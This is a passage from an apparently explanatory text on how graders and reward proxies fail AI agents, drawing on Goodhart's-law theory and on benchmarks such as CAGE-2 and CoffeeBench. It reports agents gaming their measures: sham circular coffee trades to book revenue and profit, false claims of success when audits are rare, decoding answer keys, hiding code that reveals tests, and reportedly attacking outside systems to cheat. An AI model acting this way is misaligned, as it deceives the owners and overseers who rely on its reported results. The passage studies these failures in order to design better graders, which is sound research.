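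In CAGE-2, Bates and colleagues compared the official reward with three sparse ones, all against the direct attacker. The sparse positive reward gave a point if the attacker was confined to the user computers with nothing else compromised, the sparse negative one took a point for each disruption of the operational server, and the third did both. The ground-truth scores were 1.29 for sparse positive, 1.35 for sparse positive-negative, 1.41 for the official reward and 2.77 for sparse negative. The first three are close together, and the confidence intervals for sparse positive and the official reward overlap slightly. The agents' behaviour differed much more:

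| Average per 100-step episode | Official reward | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers of user computers | 4.2 | 20.6 | 22.2 | 1.1 |
| Takeovers of enterprise servers | 21.8 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Takeovers of the operational server | 8.1 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 11.6 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 |
| Restorations | 85.6 | 66.3 | 75.2 | 28.6 |

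The relative weights in the official reward probably explain the first column. Restoring a user computer loses 1 point and saves 0.1 per step, so by itself it raises the total reward only if the attacker would otherwise have stayed for more than ten steps. Agents trained on that reward restored user computers 16 times per episode and enterprise servers 57 times. The sparse positive agents, which had no penalty for restoring, restored user computers 63 times and enterprise servers about 3 times, which kept the attacker at the edge of the network.

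Whether that is better security depends on the goal. The ground-truth score counts every machine equally, but some machines matter more to the factory than others, and the sparse positive agents let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often. In their worst 5 percent of episodes, the attacker held 3.11 machines on average, compared with 2.02 for agents trained on the official reward. Measured by the official reward, the sparse positive agents usually did a little better but occasionally did much worse, with a better median per step (−0.97 against −1.09) and a worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99).

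Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might remove the bad episodes. They also suggest that sacrificing the enterprise servers could be the surest way to protect the operational server, but call this untenable in real defence. However, Kiely and colleagues describe the defender's purpose as supporting the factory's operations, and a factory manager could reasonably prefer the agents that almost never let production stop. A ground-truth measure therefore also needs checking against the written goal. The claim that sparse rewards lead to lower-risk agents holds in Yawning Titan but not for the worst episodes in CAGE-2.

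Bates and colleagues themselves attach two conditions to sparse rewards, which are that the reward must match the goal and that the agent must encounter it often enough during training to learn from it. The sparse negative reward in CAGE-2 penalises the event the factory most needs to avoid, yet the agents trained with it suffered that event the most. This is partly because disasters become rarer as such a defender improves, which leaves it less to learn from.

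A reward for success works less well when success is rare. *Less is more?* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025), an earlier and shorter version of the study, tested a Yawning Titan setting in which the defender moves first and has no decoys. In that setting, the network ends a step clean only if the attacker rests, which it does one time in ten. In the 50-machine chain, the attacker held 12.7 machines under the sparse positive reward and 8.3 under the dense reward. When the defender had decoys, which can stop an attack in advance, the sparse positive reward led to a perfect score in every network of up to 20 machines.

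It also helped that every episode in these simulators starts with a clean or nearly clean network. But the shop starts with a backlog of alerts, and awarding a point for each day with no unrepaired holes would give policy A no points, even though it repairs nine alerts in ten.

### Revenue and profit

Owners want customers to pay them more than the goods cost, but graders often count booked sales because they are easy to read from a ledger. A simulation of the coffee trade shows that a business can book high sales without taking in more than its goods cost, even when no one is dishonest.

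Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, created a market of six firms: two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. A separate language-model agent runs each firm. The agents post listings, make offers, send each other messages, roast beans and pay invoices, and the retailers sell to simulated consumers. In the main experiment, the model under test runs one roaster for 90 days, Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms, and each agent has instructions to maximise its own net income. These are some of the results, averaged over three runs:

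| Model under test | Revenue | Net income |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $45,778 | $14,369 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $37,276 | $5,577 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $35,560 | $15,925 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $32,338 | $2,471 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had more revenue than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Sonnet made almost three times as much profit. DeepSeek's model sold nearly as much as Sonnet but made less than a sixth of the profit, because its gross margin was 18 percent and Sonnet's was 52 percent. This problem doesn't arise in the constructed shop, but only because its goods cost nothing. If the owners ever have to pay for stock, *r* will become a misleading measure even for honest agents.

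The net income subscore also leaves out how the other firms fare. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first partly by negotiating lower prices with the farmers. The two farms together earned about $3,100 in its runs, compared with $10,500 in GPT-6 Astra's, and all six firms together earned $44,000, compared with $54,300. The owner of a roaster may not mind this, but somebody who wants a healthy market would.

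### Circular trades

None of the tested models traded with the rival roaster or messaged it in those runs. Sugiura and colleagues then put both roasters under pressure by giving each a hard revenue target of $20,000 in 30-day runs, more than any model had reached in that time without a target. An agent would keep its role only if it hit the target. Neither roaster knew about the other's target. GPT-6 Astra ran Roaster A, and the researchers tried four different models as Roaster B.

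On the first day of one run, GPT-6 Astra proposed that the roasters swap their starting stock. Each would sell the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, with 90 days to pay. Consumers in the simulation never pay more than $30 for that coffee. Each firm would book $30,000 of revenue and still have 30 kilograms of coffee, and no payment would be due before the run ended. When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they made such a trade every time. Roaster A averaged $34,514 in revenue and $187 in net income.

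The researchers define a circular trade as two sales in opposite directions between the roasters. They count it as inflated if a price is more than 1.5 times the most that consumers would pay. The table shows how many runs out of three contained an inflated trade.

| Model running Roaster B | Revenue target | Net-income target, no revaluation | Net-income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
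| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trades continued when Sugiura and colleagues replaced the revenue target with a net-income target of $8,000. A designer who saw the first column of results would probably make this change, since swapping stock doesn't make a firm richer. But the swaps still raised net income, because a sale counts as income when the goods arrive, while a purchase becomes an expense only when the firm sells the goods on. In one run, each roaster sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000 that had cost about $7. Each booked a profit of nearly $12,000 and kept the kilogram it had bought on its books as stock worth $12,000. Roaster B later turned down real orders from both retailers because roasting would have used up the expensive coffee first.

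The next repair was to revalue the stock at the end of the run. The simulator writes each item down to its recent market price if that is lower than its cost. The market price is the median of ordinary sales in the last 14 days, excluding trades between firms that have both bought from and sold to each other. The $12,000 kilogram would be valued at $22.50 at most. Inflated trades became rare, as the last column shows.

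But two GPT-6 Astra agents found a way round this as well. They stopped selling specialty coffee to the retailers before the end of the run, then sold their specialty stock to each other at the highest price the revaluation would accept. This worked because the simulator values roasted specialty coffee at a fixed ceiling of $80 a kilogram if there have been no ordinary sales in the last 14 days, so each sale brings a profit and no write-down.

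These trades do not appear in the table because a specialty coffee trade counts as inflated only if its price exceeds $120. The zeros in the last column therefore make the repaired measure look safer than it is, which Sugiura and colleagues list as a limitation. The first two repairs each closed the loophole they targeted, but it would be optimistic to expect a third to close all that remain.

### Whether the agents only did as they were told

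One could object that the agents' behavior needs no explanation. The researchers told the agents that revenue was "the only metric used for evaluation and survival decisions" and that profit, costs and margins were irrelevant to the evaluation. They left the means entirely to the agents, and the simulation has no rule against trade between roasters. The agents behaved well without the target, and the inflated trades stopped when the researchers added a sentence warning of an audit or prohibiting sham sales.

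The objection holds against reading the counts as a measure of how dishonest these models are, because each cell has only three runs, GPT-6 Astra always runs Roaster A, and few employers would put such an instruction in writing. But the experiment still works as a test of revenue as a measure. A grader that scores only revenue puts a trained agent in much the same position as this prompt does, since only revenue affects its reward, however the agent obtains it. The prompt also didn't determine the outcome by itself, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked under the same target and threat but declined the swap, saying it would book revenue without economic substance.

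*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gives each scenario two versions. The "Mandated" version orders the agent to reach a certain figure on a performance indicator, while the "Incentivized" version only puts it under pressure to do well. An agent that breaks an ethical, legal or safety constraint in the second version was therefore not following an order. Across 12 models, violation rates ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 percent, and most models were at or above 25 percent. Some models later judged their own runs to be unethical, which suggests that they had the relevant standard, although a violation is easier to recognise afterwards than during a task.

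Figures can also mislead when every agent keeps to its own limit. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for groups of agents in company workflows, simulates a customer who contacts five service agents in turn. Each agent may pay compensation up to its own limit, and a finance agent reviews larger requests. The company also caps the agents' combined payments at $40 per customer per quarter. The agents can look up earlier payments before they decide, but they broke the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, and all ten models tested did so at least once.

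Under stronger performance pressure, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often. But pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because at least 17 of the 47 violations occurred under the milder of the two conditions. Ten models with three runs each could have produced at most 30 violations under high pressure. The customer was still served, and a grader that looked only at completed cases or single payments would have found nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues would call this a fault of scope. The equivalent in the shop would be counting sales in full but leaving out the refunds and credits that produced them.

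### Efficiency and the missing check

Efficiency means doing the same work with less time or money. The usual measures are running time, number of steps and total spending. None of them shows whether the agent did the same work, so an agent that does nothing gets the best figure on all three. In the shop, the policy that idles for 30 days has an efficiency of 1. *CoffeeBench* includes a scripted roaster that only waits. It costs nothing to run because it needs no language model, but it loses $2,806 in 90 days.

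In CAGE-2, the penalty for restoring machines is an efficiency term inside a security score, and the number of restorations is a natural way to measure it. The agents with the sparse negative reward looked the most efficient by this measure, with 28.6 restorations per episode compared with between 66 and 86 for the other groups. However, they made fewer restorations because they defended less, and they had the worst ground-truth score and let the attacker disrupt the operational server most often.

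Penalizing restorations did not lead the agents to make fewer of them either. Agents trained on the official reward, which penalized each restoration, made 85.6 per episode, compared with 66.3 for the sparse positive agents, which faced no such penalty. Bates and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged agents from clearing the user computers, through which the attacker has to pass. If they are right, the agents avoided low-penalty early repairs and then had to make more repairs on the enterprise servers.

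Step counts also depend on which kind of step is counted. In *CoffeeBench*, each command to the simulation takes 30 simulated minutes, and an agent has time for at most 20 a day. Looking at an invoice takes as long as paying it, so an agent that looks less gets more done in a simulated day. Writing a script takes no simulated time. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra sent more than half of its commands from a script it had written. At its lowest, it typed them one by one and needed almost twice as many calls to the model, so it cost more to run at the setting that was supposed to save money. Running time is even less stable because it also depends on hardware and server load.

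Spending on the model is easier to measure, but it can still mislead. Claude Sonnet 5.5 sold less than half as much coffee at its lowest setting as at its highest and earned far less, although Sugiura and colleagues report higher bills at low effort only for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Dividing profit by cost does not help much. At full effort, DeepSeek's model made about $1,180 per dollar of fees and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made about $380, but if the simulated dollars were real, the owner would have kept $2,469 with DeepSeek's model and $15,883 with Claude.

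Checking is the easiest work for an agent to skip, because the result usually looks the same without it. Two more of Ma and colleagues' workflows show what happens when speed matters. In one, agents review an incident that somebody has blamed on an outside supplier, although the evidence points to a cause inside the company. Reviewers investigated the evidence least in the condition that encouraged the fastest resolution. The reporter's rank also had a large effect. Reviewers repeated the false claim in 1.7 percent of runs when it came from an intern, and in 20 percent when it came from a vice-president with power over them. They also opened fewer of the records when the claim came from the vice-president.

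In the other workflow, agents decide who should review a contract. They passed over the one reviewer with access to the necessary company policy in 149 of 240 runs. Of the several changes tested, removing the time pressure produced the largest combined drop in misrouting and the largest improvement in spotting the clause that mattered. A subscore for speed would have worked against both improvements.

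In the shop example, skipping a check looks like a saving. Suppose policy A spends $1,000 of its $6,000 on testing its repairs, and the tests catch failures affecting one alert in ten, which the agent then repairs properly. If the agent stops testing, its spending falls by $1,000 and it closes the same alerts in good faith, so *s* stays at 0.9, but the share truly fixed drops from 0.9 to 0.8.

| | With tests | Without tests |
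|---|---|---|
| Spending | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Breach probability | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Value | $54,000 | $40,000 |

The score rises by 0.02 even though the value falls by $14,000. Nobody has falsified a record, and no single entry in the shop's books looks wrong.

The $1,000 saving is also easier to notice than the increase in breaches. The saving appears in every run, but there are only three extra breaches in every hundred runs, and most sets of test runs are too small to reveal that. The designers would need about 300 runs of each policy for the difference between 2 and 5 percent to be twice its standard error. They would find the difference sooner by counting successful repairs than by waiting for breaches, and they could then compare spending only between agents that had repaired the same share of alerts.

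## Estimating what optimisation does to the remaining gap

Designers may still miss a fault after checking the weights, the combining rule and the measures. The harm it does depends on how hard they, or the agent, pursue the score. Picking the best of several candidates in the constructed shop shows this. Suppose the designers have a large pool of candidate policies, in which one in 1,000 is of type C and the rest are like A. They score *n* of them and deploy the top scorer. C scores 0.98 and A scores 0.72, so they deploy a C whenever their sample contains one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999^n.

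| Candidates scored | Chance of deploying C | Average score | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.72 | $53,900 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.72 | $53,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.74 | $44,500 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.88 | −$9,200 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.98 | −$46,000 |

The grader is the same in every row. Designers who score ten candidates will probably never notice that it is flawed. With 1,000 candidates, they get a much better average score, but the shop loses money. The average value turns negative at about 780 candidates.

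Selection can only do harm in this pool, because the honest candidates are all alike. If half the honest candidates are instead like B, a candidate drawn at random is worth about $26,400. The highest-scoring of nine is worth about $53,000 on average, because a sample of nine nearly always contains an A, and A outscores B. Beyond nine candidates the average starts to fall, and by 1,000 it is about −$9,200 again. Selecting with the same grader therefore helps the owners under light optimisation pressure but loses them money under heavy pressure.

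Reinforcement learning can reach C in fewer attempts than the table suggests. Once an attempt happens to mark an alert closed without fixing it and scores well, the algorithm makes this more common in later attempts.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal, and says that they often occur together.

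The mildest mechanism, which they call regressional, arises whenever a measure contains noise. A candidate with an outstanding measurement is usually both good and lucky. If 100 copies of policy A each run the shop once, and luck with customers gives their sales a standard deviation of $10,000, the best-selling copy will make about $95,000 in sales on average. Because it is the same policy as the others, its sales next month will probably be back near $70,000. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, no inexact measure can avoid this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that it also seems the easiest mechanism to deal with, since anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can mark down extreme results accordingly.

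Extremal failures come from pushing a measure beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two subtypes. In the first, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes abruptly at some point. Their example is wind gauges that read too low in winds beyond their design limit. Similarly, suppose human managers spend between $4,000 and $6,000 a month, and the thriftier ones run better shops because they waste less. An agent that cuts spending to $500 has no waste left to cut and has stopped paying for backups. In the second subtype, the designers' model of the relationship is slightly wrong everywhere. If each extra sale brings a few more returns than the last, a straight line may describe profit well up to $70,000 of sales and badly at $200,000.

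In a causal failure, the measure and the goal are correlated for a reason that the designers' intervention doesn't affect. Shops that close alerts quickly may suffer few breaches because they employ a good engineer, but rewarding them for closing alerts quickly doesn't give them one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but selecting for length will produce longer answers that are no better.

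Adversarial failures involve another party with its own aims. For example, a firm that sells shop-running agents and knows which scanner the owners use could train its agent to repair only the holes that scanner detects. A second kind comes from the incentive itself. Manheim and Garrabrant name it after a supposedly historical story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

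An agent could create alerts in the same way. Suppose it fixes 90 of 100 alerts, then installs 100 outdated plug-ins, which set off 100 more alerts, and removes the plug-ins. It has fixed 190 of 200 alerts, and its subscore rises from 0.90 to 0.95. All of those repairs are genuine, so a grader that counted true repairs instead of closed alerts would still reward the trick.

Policy C is adversarial on this classification too, because an agent that alters the alert log in response to an incentive produces a cobra effect. If a designer altered the log, Manheim and Garrabrant would call it metric manipulation, a causal failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did not expect to observe adversarial failures, because its models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. It warned that its results might stop holding once models could. The language models that sold each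 other coffee at $1,000 a kilogram can clearly manipulate a proxy, which is a reason not to extrapolate from older experiments.

### How large the errors can get

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a very simple model of the gap:

measure = goal + error

In most of their results the error is independent of the goal. What selection does then depends on how common very large errors are.

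Suppose the goal and the error both follow normal distributions with mean zero and the same variance. A candidate that measures *m* then has an expected goal value of *m*/2, and the rest of its measurement is, on average, error. A candidate that measures 6 is worth only 3 on average, but it is still a better choice than one that measures 4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak form of Goodhart's law. Among the top candidates, the correlation between measure and goal goes to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. With an exponential error and a goal that lies between 0 and 1, the expected goal eventually levels off, and further selection neither helps nor hurts.

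Under a power law, large errors are much more common. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability that the error exceeds *x* is proportional to *x*^−2.5, a perfect candidate needs an error above 9 to measure above 10. A worthless candidate needs an error above 10, so the perfect one is about 30 percent more likely to get there. To measure above 100, they need errors above 99 and 100, and the advantage shrinks to 2.5 percent. The candidates that measure above 100 are therefore hardly better than a random draw from the whole pool.

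Among candidates that measure above 10, a higher measurement also becomes slight evidence of a worse candidate, since the worthless ones average 16.7 and the perfect ones 16.0. This happens because, when errors follow a power law, candidates that need a larger error to pass a threshold overshoot it by more on average.

For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction of the pool than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal across the whole pool. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 only justifies selecting the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995. But when the goal follows a power law with a thicker tail than the error's, outstanding candidates are more common than outstanding errors, and the measure works better the more strictly one selects.

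El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes drift towards what the system has already shown them. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest measure had a goal value of 986, while the best available was 56,539. The example shows that choosing the top candidate by a measure can give a poor result even when the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that an example this simple is not compelling evidence about real systems.

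The shop's score can't exceed 1, so its errors can't follow a power law indefinitely, but in the pool with one C in 1,000 they behave much as if they did. Measured against the goal on a scale from 0 to 1, A rates about 0.80 and C about 0.42, so the shop's score is 0.08 too low for A and 0.56 too high for C. C's error is more than 30 standard deviations from the pool's average, which would essentially never happen in a normal distribution.

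The errors also depend on the goal, because the largest one belongs to the worst policy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with this sort of dependence the expected goal can fall without limit as selection gets stricter, even if the error averages zero at every level of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises the law without assuming independence. The typical error is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and it is more useful for a designer to search for the largest error that any policy within reach could produce.

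### Why value rises and then falls in training

Training improves one policy step by step, so the random-pool model fits it only loosely. Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric account of the same rise and fall. Plotted by the visit counts used earlier, the possible policies form a solid with flat sides, with the deterministic policies at its corners. Score and goal each rise fastest in one fixed direction.

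If those directions are less than 90 degrees apart and training starts inside the solid, training at first raises the score and makes progress on the goal. Eventually it reaches a side of the solid and continues along that side in whichever direction still raises the score, which may lead away from the goal.

Imagine somebody in a room who wants to get as far east as possible but has instructions to walk north-east. At first every step takes her further east. Then she reaches a wall that runs slightly west of north. To follow the instructions as closely as she can, she walks north along it, and each step now takes her a little further west.

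The path turns each time it reaches another side, and the goal can start to fall at any of these turns. After each turn, the score also rises more slowly per unit of change in behaviour. The risk of the goal falling therefore grows with optimisation pressure, and it is smaller when the directions of the score and the goal are close together.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and made proxies by blending the two in various proportions. The true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3 percent of experiments. This percentage includes drops of any size and depends on how they drew the rewards. People don't design graders by blending random reward functions, so the result shows that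 the pattern is common, but we can't use it to predict how often the pattern will occur in a simulated company.

### A stopping rule and its price

Because the slowing of the score is a warning sign, Karwowski and colleagues turn it into a rule for when to stop training. Let θ be an upper bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop as soon as

gain in score ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the score's vector

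The step improves every goal within θ of the score above this threshold, but makes at least one of them worse below it.

The same algebra works for the shop if the three subscores replace visit counts and *s* counts real repairs. The grader's weights (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2) and the goal's (0.58, 0.38 and 0.04) are then about 20 degrees apart, so the threshold is 0.20. Suppose training would move from idling to policy A and then to the thrifty variant. The first move raises the score by 0.40 per unit of distance, so training continues, and the shop's value rises by $199,000. The second move would raise the score by only 0.06 per unit, so training stops at A and the owners avoid losing $12,000.

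The result depends on the bound, though. If *s* counts closed alerts, the move from A to C raises the reported score by 0.44 per unit of distance, and training continues to C. The figure of 20 degrees was wrong for this agent because it left out false entries. Treating them as a fourth dimension, which the grader rewards but the goal doesn't, gives an angle of about 38 degrees and a threshold of 0.45. The rule now excludes C, but it also excludes the move from idling to A, which gains only 0.40, so the agent would never start work.

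Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge both problems. If the true angle is larger than θ, the result can be as bad as with no rule. A correct bound guarantees safety, but the rule protects against every goal within the bound, most of which the designers don't hold. In their experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The proof that the rule is optimal assumes that the gains from training slow steadily. When they don't, training may stop at a poor point, but the true reward still won't fall. Designers of a real grader could estimate the angle if they had an independent way to judge what runs are worth.

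Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, doubt that anybody can find the harmful point in advance. They argue that without a mathematical description of the gap between objective and intent, developers cannot tell a harmless gap from one that becomes disastrous under strong optimisation. The shop example supports this, because designers who have seen only honest candidates don't know whether C makes up one in 1,000 of the pool or one in 100,000. The average value turns negative at about 780 candidates in the first case and about 78,000 in the second.

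But the designers could still notice the fall once it began, if they checked the real value of some of the policies they selected. Maier and colleagues worry mainly about general-purpose AI systems that resist correction. With those systems, noticing the fall afterwards would be too late, and they conclude that such systems need a limit on optimisation set on principle. That conclusion needs further premises about how such systems behave. Designers can restart a simulated shop, so they have more room to learn from mistakes.

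### Goals that the score leaves out

The angle calculation assumed that the score had a term for everything the owners value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens to the things a score doesn't mention. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot pursues a score that depends on only some of them. They assume the following:

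- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the score rises with every attribute it includes.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the robot can always gain a little of one by giving up some of another.
- The robot pursues the score all the way to its highest achievable value, or without end if there is no highest value.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.

If the robot's optimisation converges under these conditions, every attribute the score omits ends at its lowest level. If any of it remained, the robot could trade some away for a higher score.

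Their main theorem says that optimisation eventually brings the person's utility down to or below any given level, however low, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete score if and only if, for each level of utility, the feasible states that give at least that much utility form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that the person cannot stay equally well off while any attribute goes to an extreme.

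The shop meets some of these assumptions. The score omits honest treatment of customers, its weights are all positive, and an agent can sell more by describing its goods falsely. But revenue stops counting at $100,000, so an agent that has reached the cap gains nothing from further deception. A simulator also limits how badly the agent can treat its customers. And if honest descriptions brought customers back within the 30 days, honesty and sales would rise together.

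So the designers should expect the agent to sacrifice honesty where that helps it reach the cap. The cap also limits this loss, though probably by accident. Raising it to $200,000 would extend the range over which deception is rewarded.

### How much a safe score would have to contain

Marklund and colleagues measure incompleteness in bits. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed score that depends only on outcomes. For its average result to stay above their threshold for catastrophe, the score must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the designers' true preferences.

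*D* compares the threshold with the result of optimising an arbitrary score, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. *p* is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. Dividing by *p* matters because the designers don't know which outcomes will be achievable, so the score has to identify many acceptable ones in case the first turn out to be impossible.

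Marklund and colleagues conclude that specifying a safe score for a highly capable agent takes a prohibitive amount of information, but the amount depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the best possible result is 1, the threshold is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary score yields about 0.01, and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then about 2.3 bits, and specifying the score takes at least 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues have in mind a far more complex case, a coding agent that runs a company's software. They suggest that describing a single outcome in that case might take terabytes, and that the designers might need millions or billions of alternatives.

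Their proof also assumes that the desirability of one outcome is unrelated to the desirability of any other. A second version allows clusters of equally good outcomes, but the desirability of one cluster must still be unrelated to that of any other. The shop's grader is fixed and scores outcomes, as the theorem requires. However, shops with similar repairs, sales and spending are worth similar amounts, and the owners can write their whole value function in one line. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect catastrophe in the shop. It is more relevant to a simulated company with thousands of connected systems, where an agent could do harm in many unrelated ways.

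A more hopeful theorem in the same work, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns limited optimisation pressure. However few bits the designers can convey, some score within that limit, combined with some level of optimisation pressure, does better than a policy chosen with no information. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof shows that a suitable level of pressure exists but doesn't give a way to find it. In the shop whose honest candidates were half A and half B, the suitable level was nine candidates, and the designers could have worked that out only if they already knew how common C was.

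### Whether more capable agents game more

In 2022 Pan and colleagues tested how more capable agents respond to a faulty grader. For each of their nine proxies, they trained agents with neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell abruptly at a certain size. In a traffic simulation with average speed as the proxy, smaller networks let their cars merge onto the highway, and only the larger ones learned to leave them on the slip road. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted this change.

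Whether optimisation lowers the true reward seems to depend on the kind of fault in the proxy. The true reward fell under only one of the four proxies with wrong weights, but under three of the four "ontological" proxies and the one with too narrow a scope. This agrees with the shop, where bad weights lose the owners thousands of dollars and a bad measure of security loses them $100,000. But nine hand-made proxies are too few to establish a pattern, and the count depends on the kind of optimisation pressure. In the Atari game, the proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement passed the test with larger networks, but longer training on it lowered the true reward after an initial rise.

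More capability sometimes raised both rewards. When Pan and colleagues rewarded an agent flying a plane in an Atari game for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so the game score rose too.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a more recent experiment, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, in which Pin-Yu Chen's team trained language models in four environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, the models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were rare, they learned to claim success whether or not they were right, which is close to what policy C does with its alerts. They first did this by chance, earned a reward for it and then did it more often. Exploits appeared in almost all of the team's experiments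 and became more frequent as capability increased. Models that had learned one exploit could often transfer it to new tasks or find others faster.

The account gives no rates, so it is hard to say how strong the link with capability was. IBM Research presents these failures as different from ordinary reward hacking because they can occur even when the reward is correct. That doesn't fit all four environments, since one rewarded summaries for overlapping in wording with a reference text, which is a poor measure of a good summary.

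Other recent evidence conflicts on whether more capable models game tests more. Rogero (2026) compares several sources in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Cursor, which makes a programming tool, found that more capable models generally gamed their tests more, except for GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same trend, but with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench found less gaming overall among more capable models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same way.

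The exceptions suggest that how each company trains its models matters as well as capability. All four sources cover programming tasks, so they provide little evidence about agents that run simulated businesses.

Some of the disagreement may come from how hard the tasks are. Suppose an agent games a task only when it fails to solve it honestly and also finds an exploit. With made-up numbers, and with the two treated as independent, three agents might do the following on the same benchmark:

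| Agent | Fails honestly | Finds an exploit | Games the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Middling | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Strong | 10% | 90% | 9% |

Capability would appear to increase gaming in a study of the first two agents but reduce it in a study of the last two. The strong agent would game 72 percent of the tasks on a harder benchmark where it failed 80 percent of the time. One benchmark in Rogero's review supports this explanation, since models that did not game its standard tasks sometimes did so on harder versions.

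Rogero finds clearer evidence that the methods become more sophisticated. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then tried to find and decode the answer key. It succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. In its intermediate submissions, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed a task's hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face and several other organisations, apparently to cheat on tests.

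So the share of type C in the shop's pool isn't fixed. A stronger agent may find false entries more easily, along with tricks that no weaker candidate could carry out. It doesn't need to fail at the honest work first, because false entries score higher. An estimate of the danger based on one generation of agents may therefore be far too low for the next, even if the grader stays the same.

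## Testing the grader with agents built to expose it

If designers wait for a stronger agent to find a grader's worst error, they usually learn of it too late. They can look for it themselves by running agents built for the purpose, starting with those that need the fewest resources. In a simulator, they can also use information the grader doesn't have. After a test run of the constructed shop, they can count the holes still open and work out the true share of alerts fixed, *f*, and the run's value to the owners.

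### Agents that do little or nothing

An agent that does nothing should score at or near the bottom. The idle agent scores 0.2, well below policy A's 0.72 but slightly above the 0.19 of an agent that fixes three alerts in ten, sells $8,000 and spends $8,000. Yet the agent that does some work is worth $45,000 more than the idle one. That difference is three times the owners' tolerance, so the grader is unfaithful at the bottom of the scale too, and an agent early in training could learn that doing nothing scores higher than trying.

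The idle agent can also reveal mistakes in the grader's code. If a run starts with no alerts, the share of alerts closed is 0 divided by 0. A grader that treats this as 1 gives the idle shop a score of 0.6.

Published graders often fail this test. Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Grades the Graders?* that weak checks let agents score over 80 percent by submitting blank templates or unedited files. They work for Scale AI, which builds such graders, and they give few details of the cases. Shao and colleagues found that one task in a benchmark of long computer jobs gave full marks to an empty submission.

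*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 tasks in which an agent works through an industrial quality-improvement project and has to stop or change course when a statistical check fails. On every task, an agent that does nothing scores 0 and a reference solution scores 1. The paper points out that these scores show only that the grader and the reference solution agree, since both could misapply the same rule.

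Suppose the next agent is a simple rule-based script that installs whatever updates are available each morning and leaves the prices alone. It fixes six in ten alerts, makes $40,000 in sales and spends $1,500. It scores 0.57, just above the cautious shop's 0.56, although the cautious shop is worth $20,500 more.

The script also gives the designers a fixed point on the scale. Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE-DS*, test agents that build predictive models from tables of data, and they rescale each result as

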